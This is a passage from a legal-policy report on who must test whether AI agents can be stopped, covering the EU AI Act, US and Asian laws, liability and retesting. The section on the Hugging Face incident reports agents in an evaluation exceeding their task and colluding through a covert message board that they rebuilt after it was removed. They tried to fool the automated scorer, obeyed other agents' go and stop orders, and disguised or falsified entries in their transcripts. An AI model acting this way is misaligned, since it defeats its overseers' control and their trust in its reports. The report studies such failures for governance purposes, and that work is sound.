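These rules cover stopping and overriding a system better than they cover changing it. No article expressly requires testing whether an agent accepts new instructions without restoring the old ones. The closest wording is in a recital reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, under which oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and responds to its human operator. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. A provider could therefore argue that it had complied even if it never checked whether the coordinating agent restores a rule that an engineer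 has deleted, though the argument would be weak if the rule affected safety.

### What deployers must do

The retailer is the deployer of the hiring agent, and Article 26 gives it no express duty to test anything. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The recruiter must know how to use the stop button, but Article 26 doesn't specifically require anyone to check that it works when the agent is connected to the retailer's own email system.

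The provider can, however, create a testing duty through its instructions. Article 14 allows the provider to meet the oversight requirement partly through measures it identifies and the deployer carries out. If the instructions tell customers to press stop during a trial run, the retailer has to do it. The trial might reveal, for example, that the retailer's mail server keeps sending letters the agent handed over before the stop. A provider could abuse this by filling the manual with tests that no personnel department could run. Article 9 gives some protection by requiring the provider to consider the technical knowledge and training it can expect of its customers.

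If the retailer has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the agent and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. If the agent doesn't respond to its stop button, suspension may mean revoking its log-ins or shutting down a server, and the retailer would be wise to find out in advance who can do that. The retailer must also report any serious incident immediately to the provider, which can repair the queue. Article 26 doesn't require anyone to pass the report on to the model developer.

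### Agents that are not high-risk

These system-level duties don't apply to the purchasing agent, because Annex III doesn't include buying stock and the agent isn't a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus also clarified that software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

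The retailer is both provider and deployer here, but the two roles involve little work for a system of this kind. As provider, it must ensure that people who deal directly with the agent, such as a supplier's sales clerk who receives its emails, know it is an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* expressly applies this duty to agents. The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on harmful manipulation, apply to everyone. None of these duties requires the retailer to test the agent's stop button.

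| Party | Purchasing agent, built by the retailer | Hiring agent, bought from the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documents the model for builders; if the model has systemic risk, also tests it for loss of control | The same, plus a written agreement with the software company |
| Provider of the system | Retailer: discloses that the agent is an AI; no duty to test the stop button | Software company: builds in oversight, tests the system before sale, writes the instructions |
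| Deployer | Retailer: supports staff knowledge of AI; no duty to test the stop button | Retailer: follows the instructions, assigns oversight, monitors, keeps logs, suspends use when necessary |

The European Commission has confirmed in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents have no category of their own. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk, but they don't make a system built on it high-risk, because that depends on what the system is for. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating agents' safety and security.

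There is a reasonable case for leaving purchasing agents outside the high-risk rules, which protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A retailer whose agent orders four hundred garden chairs by mistake has mostly harmed itself, so it has good reason to test the stop button before relying on it. A full set of metrics, thresholds and technical documents might also cost a small firm more than the mistaken order.

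That case is weaker when the harm falls on other people. Software development isn't in Annex III either, yet in UK AISI's cyber test an agent tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project. A company could give a commercial coding agent similar access without the Act requiring it to test whether the agent stops. A simple program that ranks CVs faces stricter rules than an agent that can spend a company's whole purchasing budget. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct under which providers apply some of the high-risk requirements to other systems. A retail trade association could use one to recommend a stop test, but its members wouldn't have to follow it.

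### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company can acquire a provider's duties without writing any software. It takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate them differently. It also takes them on if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

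The change of purpose is probably the easiest to make by accident. Suppose the retailer also subscribes to a general office agent that sorts documents and drafts emails, and a personnel manager asks it to reject the weakest half of a folder of CVs. If that counts as changing the agent's intended purpose, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out the tests Article 9 requires, even though it has never seen the agent's code.

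The company that first sold the office agent then ceases to be the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the retailer. The Act already required it to supply necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For a stop test, the retailer could ask the original seller whether it had seen interrupted tasks restart, and request a copy of the system to test. The original seller could still invoke the article's protection of trade secrets.

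A seller can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendment kept this opt-out from the original Act. Its purpose is fair, since a company shouldn't have to assist a use it has forbidden. But a sentence forbidding this is easy to add to the terms of sale, and many sellers of general-purpose agents will probably include one. If a personnel manager who never read the terms then turned the agent into a high-risk system, the retailer would have a provider's duties but no right to the seller's help under this paragraph. The opt-out's wording doesn't fit a system that was high-risk from the start, so the software company couldn't use it to avoid helping an employer that puts its own name on the hiring agent.

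All of this concerns the seller of a *system*. During the negotiations over the Omnibus, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The text in the EU's Official Journal does make breaches punishable, by adding them to the offences for which the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure is the limit for small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

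The extension to model developers survived only in part. The list that includes failure modes and testing access still binds only the company that first supplied the AI system. Article 25(4) covers model developers by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added suppliers of an "AI model" to this paragraph. The old version probably covered them too, because its exception for open-source suppliers did not apply to general-purpose models, but a developer could have disputed that reading.

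The paragraph doesn't specify what the agreement must contain. The software company could argue that it can't test its hiring agent properly without a fixed model version and an account of when the model has failed to follow stop orders. This argument seems strong because the agreement must enable the provider to "fully comply" with the Act, and compliance includes testing. The developer might answer that its published documentation is enough, and a small builder could do little to challenge that.

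Both parties have a duty to make the agreement, so a builder that can't get adequate terms from a developer may itself be in breach. A regulator would presumably treat the developer that refused more harshly than the builder that asked, but the text doesn't require this. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can publish voluntary template terms for such contracts. The sentence that allows this still refers to suppliers of tools, services, components and processes, and the Omnibus didn't add models to it.

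Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt from the written agreement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The agreement is also harder to arrange for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and its developer may never learn that a hiring company uses it. Perhaps the licence could serve as the agreement, although a standard licence is unlikely to cover access for testing in much detail.

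### Dates, supervision and guidance

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; most transparency duties begin |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

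The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the 2025 date for model developers' duties, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone them. Angene's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the Commission announced it would begin enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August. A developer of a model with systemic risk must therefore already test for loss of control, but the software company has another year before the Act requires it to test its hiring agent.

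The Omnibus postponed Article 25 along with the Act's other high-risk duties, so the article's requirements for cooperation and written agreements start in December 2027 for a hiring agent. Until then, a builder that wants to know how a model fails has to rely on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

Some hiring agents will be exempt for longer, because a high-risk system lawfully on the market before its starting date stays outside most of the new rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a software company that signs up one employer in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to others. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design, even if the stop button turns out to be faulty. Agents change often, though, and a new model or an extra tool might end the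 exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising a system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products covered by EU safety law. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works, and impose daily penalties. If a model developer sold its own hiring agent, the AI Office could examine both the model's shutdown tests and the queue.

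When the software company builds the agent on a rented model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If the national authority wanted to know why 200 rejections went out after the recruiter pressed stop, it could demand the queue log from the software company. It would have to ask the AI Office for any information about the model that it couldn't otherwise obtain. The regulators, like the companies, would then have to combine evidence held in separate places.

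Late standards were one of the EU's reasons for the delay. Technical standards could specify how many stop orders a provider should test, under what conditions, and how quickly a system should halt. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, on Article 25, and on Article 26, which the Omnibus added to the list. These guidelines could clarify whether giving an office agent a folder of CVs makes it a hiring system, or how much help a model developer must give a builder. The Omnibus sets a deadline of August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety law. It sets no date for the guidelines on testing, oversight and cooperation, with a recital stating only that supporting measures should be ready "in due time".

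## Rules and liability outside the EU AI Act

If the software company also sold its hiring agent outside the EU, few rules there would require it to test the stop button before the sale. California and New York regulate only the companies that train the largest models. Colorado and South Korea have passed laws that also cover businesses further down the supply chain. Singapore has published the most detailed guidance on testing whole agents, but it is voluntary. If no rule requires a company to test, it may still have to pay for the harm a failed stop causes, and some people think this threat is enough to make companies test.

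### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one source of such risk. That is close to a failure of corrigibility, and the mention of users suggests that a customer's loss of control also counts.

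The threshold, however, is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. At $50 a chair, the purchasing agent would have to order more than 20 million garden chairs to reach the property threshold, and a court might still not count the order as a loss of property because the retailer would own the chairs.

SB 53 lets the developer choose its tests. It does not require a shutdown test, though the developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The duties apply to models, and the law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It would therefore not cover a faulty restart rule, but it might cover a coordinating agent that put its own task back in the queue, if the harm were large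 enough. The retailer can read the report that a developer must publish with each new model, but SB 53 gives the retailer no right to ask for help with its own tests.

California nearly adopted a more direct rule. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on kill switches and mandatory independent verification by that November. A developer's kill switch would have stopped the garden-chair orders, since a queue can't restart an agent that has no model to run on. But it would also have stopped every other customer's agents, so no developer would use it for a problem that small.

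New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department might use those powers to ask for more specific tests than California does. Davis Polk (2026) describes the same two tiers of developer, with the heaviest duties on the large ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

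Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares it with the other two. All three could be short-lived, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, 25 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate large models but leave states free to pass stricter laws.

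### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, divided duties between developers and deployers of AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It aimed to prevent discrimination and did not mention loss of control. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination and to give deployers documents explaining how they had evaluated the system and how to monitor it. Deployers had to assess the system's impact and, where feasible, let people appeal to a human reviewer. The Act did not require either of them to test whether a person could stop the system partway through a task.

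Colorado's legislators postponed the start of the state's 2024 AI law from February to June 2026 while they argued over replacing it. The 2024 text is therefore better evidence of how a legislature might divide the work between developers and deployers than of what Colorado requires of companies now.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, with a promised grace period of at least a year before any fines. It binds companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it. A provider of "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring systems, must have a risk-management plan and arrange for people to supervise the system. Companies whose systems were trained with a very large amount of computing power must also assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The Act doesn't prescribe a stop test, but the supervision duty covers the product as sold, and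 a hiring agent that kept sending rejections after the recruiter had pressed stop would be hard to call supervised. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so a large company has little financial reason to test.

### Voluntary guidance on whole systems

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is advice for organisations that build or use agents, and it comes closer than any of these laws to describing a system-level test. It recommends checking whether agents complete tasks, follow policies and use tools correctly, and testing them individually and together in realistic conditions. It also recommends limiting what an agent can access, requiring human approval at important points, and agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers. A retailer that followed it would probably find the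 faulty restart rule, provided its tests included pressing stop.

In its voluntary 2023 risk-management framework, the US standards agency NIST recommends that organisations have mechanisms for overriding, disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for using them. The framework wasn't written with agents in mind. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked for comments on securing agents, which it described as models combined with scaffolding software, and the next month it launched an initiative on agent standards. These steps point towards testing the whole system, but the request for comments doesn't require anyone to do so.

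Voluntary standards can still gain legal force. Colorado's 2024 text offered a defence to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework. A contract between the retailer and the software company could also make Singapore's tests a condition of the sale.

| Regime | Who is bound | Control or override | What must be tested | Owed to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
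| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Names evasion of developer's or user's control | Model, by the developer's own methods | Published reports; no help with testing |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Closely follows California | Much as in California | Published documents |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 text | Developers and deployers | Human review of decisions | System, for discrimination | Documents from developer to deployer |
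| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force, fines delayed | Developers and companies offering AI products | Human supervision of high-impact AI | Risks of the system; no stop test | Notice that a product uses AI |
| Singapore's framework, voluntary | Nobody | Human approval and limits on agents | Whole agent system, as advice | Clear information for users, as advice |
| NIST's framework and agent work, voluntary | Nobody | Override and deactivation | System, as advice | Nothing binding |

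### Who pays under EU product liability law

Liability law divides responsibility after harm has happened. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

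Suppose the software company sells an agent that directs robots in a warehouse and runs on a rented model. A worker presses stop and the robots halt. She steps into the aisle, the queue restarts the interrupted job, and a robot injures her. The software company is the manufacturer, and a product that restarts on its own after someone stops it is very probably defective. The model's developer could also be liable as the maker of a component, but only if a defect in the model made the product defective, and here the fault was in the queue. If the coordinating agent had put its own job back in the queue, the worker might have a claim against both companies and could recover the full amount from either.

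A company that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as the manufacturer of the changed product. Where no product-safety rule defines a substantial change, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and create a new hazard or increase the risk. An installer that added its own restart rule to the warehouse agent and resold the agent could therefore take over the software company's liability for that rule. If the software company added the rule through an update, it would remain liable and couldn't argue that the product was safe when it was sold.

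The Directive also suits products that change with use. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court judging whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to learn or acquire new features after the sale. An agent that learned from its memory to treat a stop command as a temporary fault could therefore be defective even if it halted promptly on its first day.

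The Directive compensates people for injury, including recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It doesn't compensate companies or cover purely financial loss, so the retailer can't use it to recover the price of the garden chairs, nor can a rejected applicant recover lost wages.

Contract law matters more for the chairs. Reed and colleagues cite the United Nations' model law on automated contracting, a template that countries may adopt. Under it, a company that uses an automated system is responsible for the resulting contracts unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The retailer would normally have to pay for four hundred garden chairs. It might not have to if the same order arrived for the ninth time in an hour, because the seller should then have realised that something was wrong.

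### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-known lawsuit over agents that escaped control concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

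The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they shared a service for installing software packages and learned to leave one another messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

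OpenAI had already corrected part of the problem. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, the security team blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. By 8 July, agents had built another board. This doesn't prove that any agent knowingly defied an order, because a new agent might not have known about the old board. A system-level test would still record a failed correction, because the same behaviour returned within days.

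Agents also developed their own stop orders. METR found messages such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and OpenAI describes agents waiting for another agent's permission to continue. One agent paused because it doubted that the attack was authorised, and another then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. An agent that follows other agents' orders to stop or continue may halt reliably and still be outside its owner's control.

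OpenAI trained the model, assembled the test system and ran it, though other companies supplied some components, including the package service. Even with OpenAI as developer, builder and user at once, the necessary knowledge was not in one place. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May. A retailer and a developer with a contract between them are unlikely to share information better by default.

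### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the public, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state describes the attack as foreseeable and as one of at least 80 incidents.

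*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by withholding details of those incidents. The state wants an order against unfair practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant's penalty would be $200,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer separately. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices.

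OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has yet decided whether the safeguards were legally inadequate, whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, or whether testing a model can be a public nuisance. A non-profit had already sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

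The state's announcement doesn't base either claim on SB 53, which would be an awkward fit. Under that law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. That clause might apply, because METR found agents disguising some of their commands in their own transcripts during a test of hacking skill. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

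The court's decision is unlikely to clarify how a developer and its customers should divide testing, because OpenAI held all the roles. It could establish how carefully a company must contain its own tests. That would matter to anyone who wants developers to run thousands of realistic stop trials, because agents in a realistic trial can do real damage.

### Whether liability makes testing rules unnecessary

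People who favour liability over testing rules argue that a company that must pay for the harm when its agent fails to stop will test without being told to. It knows its own system, so it can choose better tests than a regulator and change them when the software changes. A stop test that a regulator designed for today's job queues might soon apply only to software nobody uses. Liability also covers coding and purchasing agents, which the EU's high-risk rules leave out.

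Courts have shown some willingness to hold businesses responsible for what their software does. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a US court that let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, rejected applicants could sue Workday as well as the employer. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss all the claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies, according to the National Law Review. Those claims included strict liability and negligence. These were early rulings, and the two US courts let claims proceed without upholding them.

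The argument depends on companies expecting to pay for most of the harm they cause. Suppose that a yearly stop test costs the software company $5,000 and would prevent a failure that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost other people $200,000. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so a company that expected to pay all of it would buy the test. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, its expected bill would be

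0.05 × $200,000 × 0.25 = $2,500,

and it would save money by not testing.

One in four may be optimistic when several firms have built a system. A victim has to show which part failed and that the failure caused the harm, but the developer has the model's reasoning and the builder has the queue log. The National Law Review notes that developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming, as the usual tests for a design defect require. Reed and colleagues add that legal responsibility for machines generally depends on what someone could foresee and what precautions they took. They cite a scholar who thinks that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers this last point well by noting that liability usually depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way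 it came about. After several published incidents, few companies can claim to be surprised that an agent exceeded its instructions.

Causation is the harder problem. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. An injured warehouse worker would have much less access and would face at least two companies, each with reason to blame the other.

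Lawmakers and courts can make claims easier to prove. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence cases. If a model did something closely resembling a deliberate wrong or crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. The revised EU Directive already lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the victim has shown that they are likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

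These measures help the victim more than they help divide the testing. If the injured worker can recover everything from either company, she will probably choose the richer one, which is often the model developer. To get any money back, the developer then has to prove the builder's share from the same tangled logs. A builder that expects the developer to pay has little reason to test its queue. Making the deployer pay regardless of fault would be simpler, but *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that this could discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A small firm might also be unable to pay for a large accident, even if it was clearly at fault.

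Testing rules make liability easier to enforce. Under the EU Directive, courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Moses explains that California's SB 813, which sets up voluntary audits by government-approved verifiers, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. If a rule required the software company to test the stop button and keep the results, the injured worker's lawyer could ask for the results of any trial in which the queue restarted after someone pressed stop.

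## Who must retest when the model or the scaffold changes

By the time a lawyer asks for the results of a stop test, the developer may have replaced the model, and the engineers may have rewritten the prompts or given an agent another tool. A different scaffold, or even one changed sentence, can alter how often a model stops, so an old result covers the changed system only if the change didn't affect anything that matters to stopping. Under EU law, which company must judge whether it did depends on what changed, and no company is responsible for judging most changes to the purchasing agent.

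### Who makes each change and who notices it

The company that makes a change knows about it. The company whose test results the change spoils often doesn't.

| Change | Who makes it | Who may not notice | Legal test in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version, announced | Developer | Deployer, if it bought the agent from someone else | Code of Practice for the model; substantial modification for a high-risk system that uses it |
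| Update behind the same model name | Developer | Builder and deployer | The same |
| New tool or sub-agent | Builder | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Substantial modification |
| Edited system prompt | Builder | Developer and deployer | Substantial modification |
| Wider permissions | Deployer | Builder and developer | Substantial modification, which would make the deployer the provider |
| Replaced safeguard | Any of the three | The other two | Code of Practice for the developer's safeguards; substantial modification for the system's |

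The substantial modification test applies only to high-risk systems, such as the software company's hiring agent. The retailer can rebuild its purchasing agent every week without facing any legal test, as long as it doesn't use the agent for a high-risk purpose.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, similarly sorts changes into changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. Organisational changes are easy to forget because the software stays the same. If the employer moves oversight of the hiring agent from its own recruiters to an outside contractor, the stop button still works, but the contractor's staff may not recognise a bad batch of rejections.

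An update is hardest to detect when the model's name stays the same. Schnurr notes that companies commonly compare versions by sending randomly selected users to an updated model, sometimes with their consent. If a developer sent a tenth of the retailer's requests to a version that ignored 10% of stop orders, and the rest to a version that ignored 1%, the retailer would measure an average failure rate of 1.9% without knowing that it was testing two models.

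### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which is the provider's check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system has gone on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

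Suppose the software company gives its hiring agent a sub-agent that telephones applicants. The company would first check whether its original assessment covered this change. If not, it would ask whether the change affects compliance, including with the requirement that a recruiter can bring the system to a safe halt. The change clearly affects that requirement, because the sub-agent could be in the middle of a call when the recruiter presses stop.

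A new assessment need not repeat every old test. The Act's concept of substantial modification builds on EU product law, which the Commission explains in its 2022 "Blue Guide". According to Schnurr, under the Blue Guide companies don't have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. The software company could therefore add the telephone sub-agent without retesting whether its scoring treats men and women alike.

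Skipping tests that a change doesn't affect saves less work than expected for stop tests. A stop order has to reach every component that can act, so a new sub-agent can invalidate an earlier result even if the existing agents don't change. The company can fairly call its old stop test unaffected only if the change involves nothing that can act, start or resume work, or pass on an order. A new logo on the recruiter's screen would meet this condition, but a new model wouldn't, because every agent in the system uses it.

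The word "affected" is also a problem. Under the Blue Guide, a change is substantial only if it creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, and a software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. The Act's definition has no such condition about risk, so read literally, it might cover a repair that removes the queue's faulty restart rule, because the repair affects whether the agent complies. Companies would then have a reason to leave a stop button broken, since they would have to reassess the product before fixing it. The Blue Guide's reading is more sensible, and a regulator would probably adopt it.

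Providers can avoid much of this by planning ahead. For systems that keep learning after their sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. The general definition also excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment. For example, the software company could plan to adopt newer versions of the same model only if each passes a fixed set of stop trials before any customer receives it.

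The company could instead write a vaguer plan, stating only that it will update the model from time to time. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment, because its breadth determines who has to reassess what later. The software company assesses its own hiring agent, so no outsider would object to a vague plan before the sale. A regulator could check a plan that specifies the test, the number of trials and the failure rate at which the company will return to the old version. Without those details, the exemption for planned changes could cover nearly any change.

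### A swapped model, a hospital and an assistant that acquires tools

Schnurr discusses several cases in which it is unclear how these rules apply. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. If none of this was foreseen in the original assessment, the changes are likely to be substantial.

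Deciding who must retest is harder when the change is smaller. The personnel department might only adjust the scoring weights through a control panel that the vendor supplied, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that predicts much more or less accurately. Schnurr doesn't settle either case. The answer to the second depends on which changes the vendor anticipated in its own first assessment. Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a system will stop, so a vendor that saw better rankings from the new model might install it and never find out that it stops less reliably.

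A developer may also change the model behind an existing name. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so on a literal reading, a developer whose update changed how the hiring agent stops could become the provider of that agent and of every other high-risk system on the same model. Nobody seems to intend this. But if the developer doesn't become the provider, the software company must reassess its product because of a change it didn't make or know about.

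Schnurr's hospital uses four AI systems from four vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before an operation. System B uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and system C uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. System D allocates beds, partly on the basis of C's output. The vendor of A then releases an update, covered by its change plan, that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. B and C now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them on. As a result, C may miss patients who are getting worse, even though C itself has not changed.

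The same thing could happen among the retailer's agents. A better forecasting agent might recommend many small orders instead of a few large ones. More orders would be in progress whenever a buyer pressed stop, so the queue would have more interrupted tasks to restart. A test of the forecasting agent alone would show only that the forecasts had improved.

Schnurr leaves open where in such a chain the substantial modification occurs and who is responsible for it. The hospital seems the best candidate to retest, since it connected the systems and is the only party sure to know about all four. But it is a deployer with no express duty to test, and it can act only if A's vendor tells it about the update. Schnurr finds little in the Act about such notices. The Act doesn't appear to require even a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider, and it is unclear how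 far providers must monitor what their customers do.

In Schnurr's third problem, the provider of a general office assistant that isn't high-risk adds tools and planning, so the assistant can act with much less supervision. It might then start sorting job applicants as a step in a larger task, although nobody deployed it for hiring. The substantial-modification test compares a changed system with an assessed original, but the original assistant was never assessed. The rule that makes a company a provider when it changes a system's purpose doesn't fit well either, because the new purpose emerged from the assistant's own behaviour.

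The European Commission addressed part of this in draft guidelines in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft covers interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a hiring task among several agents. But Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will follow. The draft doesn't settle who must repeat the stop-button test after the assistant is given tools.

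Schnurr suggests that future guidance could include worked examples of substantial and routine changes, as the EU's guidance on medical software does. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, includes a test of whether an update opens a new route for attackers or changes the likelihood of a known risk. An engineer could apply a similar test to stopping an agent, by checking whether a change gives any component a new way to start work, resume it or miss an order to stop.

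### What obliges the developer to test again

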